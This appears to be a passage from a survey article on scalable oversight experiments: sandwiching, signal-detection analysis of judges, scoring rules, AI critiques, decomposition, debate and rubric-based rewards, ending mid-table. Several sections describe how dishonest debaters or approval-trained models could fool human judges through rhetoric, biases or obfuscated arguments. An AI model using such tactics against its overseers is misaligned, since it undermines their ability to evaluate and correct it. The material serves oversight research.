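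Experts in theoretical computer science also debated each other with a layperson as judge. In the first debate, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the expert who was lying, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In the second, the judge could ask questions throughout. Experts are also imperfect stand-ins for AI because most of them have practised explaining the truth, not constructing a consistent falsehood. A judge who can tell when an expert is lying may therefore still believe a model that has trained against thousands of judgements.

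A newer design uses research finished after the model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised the result. Epoch AI's test with a recent training technique and Kirgis and colleagues' test with two unpublished papers both worked this way. An experimenter could also ask judges to predict which of several proposed experiments will succeed, then check their predictions against the results. These tasks are realistic, but the original paper is only one good answer to its question, and its conclusions may be wrong. The supply of papers also runs out, because each one becomes useless for testing newer models that have trained on it.

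### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they evaluate the result. If non-experts can match expert supervision this way on many tasks, the same methods might still work when the model is better than every available expert.

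*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test. Participants answered two sets of multiple-choice questions and could ask a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, now far out of date, anything they liked. The first set, MMLU, consists of exam questions, many of them specialised. The second, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes for each story.

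| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model thus closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the experts. The study had only ten participants, five for each task. The researchers removed the best person from each group because these two did better alone than the model did, and so were not really non-experts. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which is impossible for judges of a fuzzy task. No experts took part, since the questions came with answers. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations and presented the study as a proof of concept.

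The gain doesn't show that people could catch the model's mistakes, because trusting the model whenever they didn't know an answer could also have raised their scores. On questions with four options, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%, like the participants who worked alone. If this person instead uses the model's answers for the rest, and the model gets 57% of those right, its score when asked directly, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. That matches what people with the model achieved on MMLU. The model probably did worse on questions that people also found hard, so this can't be the whole explanation.

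In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found signs of this strategy in Bowman and colleagues' data. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on subjects that people would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that participants would have scored by always copying the model.

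In the second study, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since a true statement in a wrong answer may have reassured people about the rest.

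Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw only the model's answer, as we would expect if most of the people who saw the answer largely copied it. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that seeing the model's answer first can hold good judges back.

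*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching beyond multiple-choice questions. A user directs a model without having enough software expertise to specify or check a program. An expert who took no part in the work then judges how closely the result matches what the user wanted. This restores the expert's role, but it means the ground truth is also a human judgement.

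### Leniency and discrimination

Overall accuracy can hide how judges succeed or fail. A judge who accepts everything from a model that is right 75% of the time will be 75% accurate and catch no errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, separately measures how well a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones and how willing the judge is to accept answers in general.

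The theory assumes that each output gives the judge an impression of quality, which varies along a normal curve. Right outputs make a better impression on average, and the judge accepts any output whose impression is above some threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

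Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge who can't tell right from wrong has a d′ of 0. The threshold, or criterion, is

c = −½ × (z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted))

A negative *c* means that the judge leans towards accepting. In an invented case, a developer tests a group of judges before and after training a model on their approval:

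| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

The false positive rate has risen from 40% to 60%, mainly because the judges have become more lenient. Their d′ has hardly changed, so they still tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. Taken alone, the rise in false positives would look as though the model had learned to fool people.

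Overall accuracy is a confusing measure of the same change because it can fall or rise depending on the share of outputs that are right. It falls from 70% to 65% if half the outputs are right, but rises from 75% to 77.5% if three-quarters are.

Leniency still does harm, because training on these judgements would reward more wrong outputs. But it has a different remedy. The developer can ask lenient judges to be stricter, while judges who have lost the ability to discriminate need better information or more time. (Leniency alone does not explain Wen and colleagues' results. For their passages with the general reward, a rough calculation from the published error rates gives a d′ of about 0.5 before training and 0.1 after.)

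The same analysis shows how little checking participants did in Recchia and colleagues' first study. The model's answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. Together with the overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that they accepted about 82% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.6. Even this figure overstates how well they checked. In 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it, and in another 12 the participant made a lucky slip, already knew the answer, broke the rules or learned nothing useful. That leaves only 40 of the 192 cases in which the participant seems to have caught the error by questioning the model.

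*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. It warns that a test that counts only caught errors will reward suspicion, because someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score. A fair test also includes surprising but true statements and counts how often people wrongly change those statements.

A single test usually contains few errors, so a judge may catch all of them. The share caught is then 100%, and z and d′ are infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number caught and 1 to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 / 5, or 90%. This makes the estimate finite, but it is still very uncertain, so researchers should combine several tests.

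### Paying judges for honest confidence

An experimenter learns more if judges also say how confident they are, and a developer could use this information to weight their judgements. The payment must then reward honesty. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that an output is right. Under a simple scheme, the judge reports a probability *r* and receives *r* dollars if the output is right and 1 − *r* dollars if it is wrong. The judge then earns the most on average by reporting *r* = 1 instead of 0.7.

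A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. The best known derives from the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the payment is one dollar minus this score, the judge can expect the following:

| Reported probability | Simple payment | Brier payment |
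|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| 70% (honest) | $0.58 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.66 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $0.70 | $0.70 |

The general proof is short. If the judge's real belief is *p*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when *r* = *p*. The judge therefore receives the same penalty for exaggerating as for understating by the same amount.

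A bonus for correct answers doesn't encourage judges to report their confidence honestly, because it pays the same for a lucky guess as for a confident answer. Recchia and colleagues offered some freelancers $15 for every correct answer, and these participants still became more confident in the model's wrong answers. A proper scoring rule would have paid them less for that overconfidence, although it can't give judges knowledge they lack. Awarding a prize only for the best score would bring back the incentive to exaggerate, since the winner is often someone who made extreme claims and was lucky.

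Good Brier scores don't prove that judges can find errors either. If a model is right 75% of the time, someone who reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often the answers are right, but they haven't helped the developer identify the wrong ones. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants who saw the model's arguments for both answers had worse Brier scores than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that participants who didn't see the arguments deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

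All scoring rules need a ground truth. If a developer instead pays judges for matching other judges, the rule rewards them for honestly predicting the majority view. The experts in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* would have earned well under this scheme.

### Why results may not carry over

People who take part in online studies may not work like the people whose judgements train a model. Recchia and colleagues worried that the crowd workers in their first study had not tried hard enough, and spent a median of only about seven minutes on each question. For the second they chose freelancers who had completed a trial task conscientiously, and paid most of them over $800. The pattern was the same, which suggests that laziness was not the main cause. (Even so, at least one freelancer delegated the work to somebody else.)

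Time limits can affect an experiment's results as well as how much effort participants make. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a simulation of how court staff review requests for a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Real staff spend about four minutes on each case, but the researchers allowed participants ten because they were inexperienced. When the time ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, which would make a slow participant look lenient. It is hard to know how closely a novice's ten-minute review resembles the work of a professional who takes four.

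Errors are usually much more common in experiments than in real work, because otherwise judges would have to read thousands of outputs to see a few errors. The judges in the invented case accept 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. If half of the outputs are wrong, three out of four rejections are justified. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, then among 10,000 outputs the judges catch 60 errors and wrongly reject 1,980 good outputs, so 97% of their rejections are mistakes. To avoid this, they would need much stronger evidence before rejecting an output, and would then miss more real errors. The calculation also assumes that the judges stay alert, which is difficult when almost everything they read is fine.

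An experiment samples both judges and questions, and either sample can be too small. Bowman and colleagues collected hundreds of answers, but from only four people per task after exclusions, so they could say little about how other people would do. Carro and colleagues asked each person only once, which prevents one debate from influencing the next judgement but requires many more people. With one answer per person, an experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 106 people with 48 questions each would give them a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points. They also registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a predicted one.

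The most serious problem is that experimenters choose tasks that have known answers. A method may work on exam questions because the judge can check some of the facts, and fail on a safety assessment where even specialists don't know which facts matter. No experiment with known answers can directly show how a method would perform on such an assessment. Suitable tasks also become scarcer as models improve. By 2025, leading models matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, which leaves little room for sandwiching, where experts must outperform the model.

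Experiments can get closer to fuzzy tasks by using partial ground truth, where only part of the right answer is known. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which economists sent out about 5,000 résumés, some with names that sounded white and some with names that sounded African American. Nobody knows which applicants an employer should have called back, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. An experimenter could also check whether judges change their verdict on a research plan when only its tone changes. This test can reveal a bias even if nobody knows how good the plan is, but judges who pass it may still be wrong about the plan's quality.

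### The UK institute's research programme

The research agenda on human judgement from the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, assumes that a model knows more than its judges, that its outputs have a quality that is knowable in principle, and that developers use the judgements for training. It then asks how to arrange the judging so that training still produces good outputs. Besides pooling, discussion and confidence weighting, it proposes experiments on:

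- how long judges should spend on each output, since slower judgements also mean fewer of them, and the best policy may be to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases
- which questions judges should put to the model, and whether they choose informative ones
- whether judges ignore weaker AI assistants or follow them slavishly
- whether small changes to the input of an oversight method produce large changes in its verdict
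- how to keep auditors attentive when nearly everything they see is harmless

These questions are open, and the agenda includes no results from funded projects. Other work partly answers some of them. For example, participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues followed the model too readily, though they were judging the model's own answers rather than advice from a weaker assistant.

The five bottlenecks that Voudouris and colleagues identify in human supervision each call for a different kind of experiment, and the right-hand column suggests one:

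| Bottleneck | Possible experiment |
|---|---|
| Judgement that is biased and depends on context | Change only the tone or wording of an output and see whether verdicts change |
| Values that differ and conflict | Let judges share what they know and record which disagreements remain |
| Limited attention | Vary how rare planted errors are and how many outputs each judge checks |
| Difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise | Run an AI agent's task both ways in a simulation and ask judges which way went better |
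| Limited expertise | Compare non-experts, with and without help, with specialists |

Only some of these experiments require an answer key. When values conflict, there may be no right answer to score against. Voudouris and colleagues note in a workshop proposal that people's values may also change as they interact with AI systems. None of the designs addresses this problem, and an experiment that measures judges once, before they have used a model for months, would miss such a change.

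## Helping judges with critiques, debate and AI assistance

Judges in the second study by Recchia and colleagues saw an AI model's answer, researched the question online and still accepted many of its mistakes. AI models can also help judges by pointing out flaws in another model's work, splitting a large question into smaller ones, arguing against a copy of themselves, or finding evidence and leaving the verdict to the judge.

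### Critiques

A critique is a list of alleged flaws that the judge reads alongside the output. It should help because confirming a flaw is usually quicker than finding it. A judge might need an hour to find a bug in a long program, but only a minute to confirm it once a critique names the line.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found more flaws. OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues report in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

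Developers can make a critic report more problems, but then more of its reports are false. Suppose a program has four bugs. A cautious critic reports two of them and one that does not exist, while a thorough critic reports three real bugs and six imaginary ones. A judge who can recognise the false reports should prefer the thorough critic despite the extra work, but one who believes every report will mark down good code. The judges who most need a critic are the most likely to make this mistake, because they are the least able to tell when the critic is wrong.

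Much of the newest evidence on critiques comes from peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors. About half (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. These are opinions about the reviews, so they don't show whether the AI reviews helped anyone judge the papers more accurately.

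In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist reported that an AI reviewer had noticed a physiologically impossible value in a paper, caused by numbers given in the wrong order. Another objected to an AI criticism because the research may have aimed to approach an existing method's accuracy with less computation, not to exceed it. A critic can find the first flaw by reading carefully, but whether the second criticism is valid depends on the goal of the research.

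A shared critique can also make judges less independent. In a tiny feasibility study for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored all four people to the same view. Their closer agreement would then not be an improvement, and their four ratings would give little more information than one.

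### Splitting a judgement into parts

Someone who can't judge a research plan as a whole may still be able to check whether the sample is large enough and whether a cited paper supports the claim. Decomposition means splitting a judgement into smaller questions like these. Some of the questions have clear answers, but whether the plan is worth a year's work is still a matter of judgement, and someone still has to weigh the parts against each other. Errors also accumulate. If a judge answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten answers are right only about 60% of the time.

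Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had the model GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average. The model answered every subtask and stated its confidence. People answered those on which its confidence was below 80%, and could also correct the others. The model then combined everything into a final answer. The researchers tried this on questions where the model had been least sure of its answer:

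| Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions about long stories (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Factual questions that require web search | +10 points |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | −41.7 points |

These figures are rough, since the test covered only 122 questions in total. Human judgement probably contributed little to the gain on the stories, because the model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people.

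Decomposition failed on the deception task because the model split up the wrong question. Judges were supposed to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about the AI system's behaviour. Choosing the right parts is itself a fuzzy task, and a judge who sees only the parts may not notice that one is missing.

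In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the overall goal. But on a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

### How debate is meant to work

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a four-step method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer alone.

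1. Two copies of a model each defend a different answer to the same question.
2. They take turns giving arguments and attacking each other's.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner.

Debate relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a model trained to win debates should learn to defend the truth, because its opponent will expose any lie.

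Debate can also reduce how much a judge has to check. In the recursive version, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks the one it thinks is false, and they repeat the process with that claim. If every claim breaks into ten smaller ones and this happens six times, the full argument rests on a million basic claims, but the judge only has to check the one the debaters end on.

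### Debate with human judges

Researchers have mostly tested debate by assigning a correct answer to one side and a wrong one to the other. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers argued for each answer to a question about a story and picked supporting quotes. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story, the quotes and the arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes.

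In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judges, who could see only the passages that debaters quoted. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They regard consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF.

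In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology.

| Study | Judges | Share correct with debate | Share correct in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
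| Parrish and colleagues, one argument per side | 194 | No clear gain | Story and quotes only: highest accuracy |
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | 16 | 72.2% | Story and quotes only: 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 participants in the whole study | 84% | Consultancy: 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Same group | 78% | Consultancy: 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 70.1% (63.2% before) | Consultancy: 60.0% (61.4% before) |
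| Carro and colleagues | About 170 in these two conditions | 57.6% (41.3% before) | Consultancy: 48.8% (51.3% before) |

In the second study, judges could also abstain. When the researchers rewarded them more for abstaining when unsure, they gave fewer correct answers overall, and the arguments still didn't help.

In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid a text from the judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

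### Why the results differ

The judges' access to the text explains part of the difference. When they could look at the story, quotes helped them and arguments did not. They seem to have needed help finding the relevant passages but not interpreting them. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study depended entirely on the debaters. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, yet the judges were usually right. The quotes alone can't explain this, because consultants revealed more of the story (5.8%) and the judges they advised did worse. Without an opponent, a dishonest consultant could leave out the decisive passage.

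The studies also used different controls. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with showing judges the evidence without arguments, while the later studies compared it with consultancy, in which the consultant is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest human consultants deceived judges in 40% of cases. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without helping judges more than a good set of quotes would.

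*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a fairer control, though with an AI model as the judge. In "double consultancy", the judge sees a separate case for each answer, but neither side replies to the other. On easy questions, the judge was 82.5% accurate with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with ordinary consultancy. On hard ones, its accuracy was 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy came from showing the judge both sides, and the exchange between them added a few points at most.

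Debate also depends on the debaters' skill. GPT-4 debated poorly in 2023. More than a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, and when it acted as a consultant, judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Current models argue much better, so these results may not apply to them. In 11 of the 24 human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. A more skilled debater might have used it, but dishonest debaters would improve as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games, where every method, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

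The ten-point advantage in Michael and colleagues' study is uncertain because it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), members of the research team took part, and the consultancies began months after the debates, with a partly different group of people.

Judges in the two newest studies in the table had opinions before they started. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy raised it by 5 points among sceptical judges but lowered it by 7.5 points among mainstream ones. The main danger of consultancy was that it led judges to abandon correct answers. Judges who were right at first kept the right answer only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

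Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

The judges in Carro and colleagues' debates may have done no better than guessing. The percentages imply that there were 92 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68% for their final accuracy, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The difference from the final accuracy after consultancy could also be due to chance. Their task was harder in one respect than that of Michael and colleagues' judges, who knew that some of what they read was true because the software marked genuine quotes. Carro and colleagues' debaters had about 100 words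 per turn and no source text to quote from, so a confident falsehood could look the same as a confident truth.

However, judges who felt sure after a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues combined their standard debates with those that groups later discussed. Across both, 61.3% of all post-debate answers were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of answers were that confident, so a developer who trained on these alone would need to collect about 3.6 times as many judgements to get the same amount of data.

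### Winning by rhetoric

If judges respond to how an argument sounds, a debater trained to win will learn to sound right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this, using detective stories, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and 369 people each judged one debate without reading the story. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or presenting information in an order meant to anchor the judge.

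These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was true or false. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so the effect may be larger than that of ordinary rhetoric. But training a model on thousands of verdicts would also select for techniques that work, in much the same way.

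Judges were right only about half the time overall: 63% when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but differences between the stories could also explain it, because the experiment used only four stories and, within each story, the same side always spoke first.

Noticing the manipulation may protect judges. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict, rather than motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better judges already, but a developer could test whether asking everyone to list the physical evidence before deciding makes them more accurate.

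### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument that the honest one can't refute. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 after OpenAI ran debates between people. The dishonest side gave a long argument with a well-hidden flaw, now known as an obfuscated argument. Some debaters also won by using ambiguous language. UK AISI's research agenda explains that Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to counter this ambiguity. It lets a debater question a snapshot of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The snapshot doesn't include the later arguments, so the opponent's earlier statements can't be reinterpreted to fit them. Researchers can save a snapshot of an AI model but not of a person, and Michael and colleagues did not use the method.

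Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of hidden flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. This debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the 100 claims is false. The honest debater can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Finding the false claim requires locating a factor, which may take far too long. If the honest debater guesses, they have a 99% chance of attacking a true claim and losing.

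The judge can't simply believe a debater who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99% chance of containing no factor. Across 100 ranges, that amounts to one expected factor, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without identifying the false claim. The prover can't identify it either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

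The method works only if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. This may be difficult for people, because few can tell 99% confidence from 99.9%. An estimator who gives each range 99.9% instead of 99% expects only 0.1 factors and will probably accept the argument. UK AISI's agenda lists a trial with human participants as an open problem, and nobody seems to have published one yet.

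### When two judges are worse than one

Human judges can also work with an AI grader that has already evaluated the output. They over-rely on it if they accept its verdict when it is wrong, and under-rely on it if they reject its verdict when it is right. Let *A* be the share of cases where the AI is right, *a* the share of its right verdicts that the person keeps, and *c* the share of its wrong verdicts that the person corrects. The accuracy of the pair is then

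*A* × *a* + (1 − *A*) × *c*

and the pair beats the AI alone only if

(1 − *A*) × *c* > *A* × (1 − *a*)

In other words, the person must correct more errors than they introduce. If the person wrongly overrules one right verdict in ten, they must correct this many of the wrong ones to break even:

| Accuracy of the AI | Share of its errors the person must correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 15% |
| 75% | 30% |
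| 88% | 73% |

A careful person can therefore improve a mediocre AI grader but make a good one worse. Developers can avoid some of this harm by asking people only about cases the AI is likely to get wrong.

Jain and colleagues, who did most of their work at Google DeepMind, combined human and AI ratings of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and the share of ratings that agreed was used as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these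 same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. Search results and quotes were the only help that improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. They raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and left it about the same when the AI was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. A debate display, which made a full case for each verdict, prevented this over-reliance, but raters were no more accurate than without help.

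The combined accuracy was 91.3% when the human raters were given quotes. But some of these raters had practised in earlier rounds, which affected the results. In a later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without any help, and the quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made the raters less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still improves accuracy.

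Other tasks have shown smaller gains. When Xu and colleagues combined verdicts in this way, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. On deception, the model's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. When people saw the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted its correct answers. They did not get significantly better at the questions it had got wrong.

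Shi and colleagues chose eight sets of safety-related questions on which people and models both made many mistakes. Three-person committees were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Always picking whichever was right would have given 78.0%, so there was much to gain. They tested two kinds of help, which had different effects on accuracy overall but a similar effect on the model's errors:

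| | Without help | Three candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| On questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| On questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

With either kind of help, the committees corrected far fewer of the model's errors. They recognised 89.7% of the plans that an AI agent should not have carried out when they had no help, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the subtasks. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and on some questions the models whose errors the researchers counted could search the web while the assistants could not. But its results agree with those of Jain and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues. People still followed the model when they were shown several answers. On one deception dataset, when the model's first choice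 was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though the answers were in random order.

Shi and colleagues also tried 260 ways of choosing between human and AI verdicts by confidence. Even with the best rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. Such a rule sends a case to a person only when the AI seems unsure, so it misses errors the AI makes with confidence. The researchers suggest asking people for their own verdict before they see any advice, and testing this on cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

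## Written rubrics and AI graders in place of human judges

A developer who combines human and AI verdicts still needs people to read outputs. Most of that reading becomes unnecessary if people write a rubric and an AI grader applies it to every output. People then use their judgement to write or approve the criteria and to test whether the grader applies them correctly.

Rubrics come from education. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers first used them to evaluate models and later turned the scores into training rewards. A rubric can ask for one overall mark, a mark on each of several qualities, or yes-or-no answers to many small questions. For training, researchers mostly use yes-or-no questions, which leave the grader less to decide.

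### From criteria to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a six-step procedure to train a small language model on questions in medicine and science.

1. A stronger language model writes a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. It sees a reference answer, which stands in for an expert.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). The researchers give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
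3. The model in training writes 16 responses to the question.
4. An AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each response meets each criterion. A response meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake.
5. A program calculates the reward, which is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.
6. The training algorithm makes responses that scored above the average of the 16 more likely, and the others less likely.

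In a variant that worked slightly better, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Among other things, the rubric requires the right formula, a recommended dose of about 150 milliequivalents, and an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the problem at first. The grader doesn't need to know any medicine to see whether a response recommends that dose. But if the reference answer is wrong, training rewards every response that repeats the mistake.

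No person writes or scores anything in these six steps. The only human judgement comes from the reference answers, and stronger AI models may have written some of those. The steps are automated because of the scale of the work. With 20,000 questions, 16 responses to each and 7.5 criteria per response, one pass through the data requires about 2.4 million checks, which would take one person roughly ten working years at 30 seconds per check.

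### A high total for the wrong answer

Suppose a patient feels dizzy and asks whether to stop taking a blood-pressure drug. Stopping some of these drugs suddenly is dangerous, so the rubric makes that warning essential. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, three invented responses score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against stopping suddenly | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
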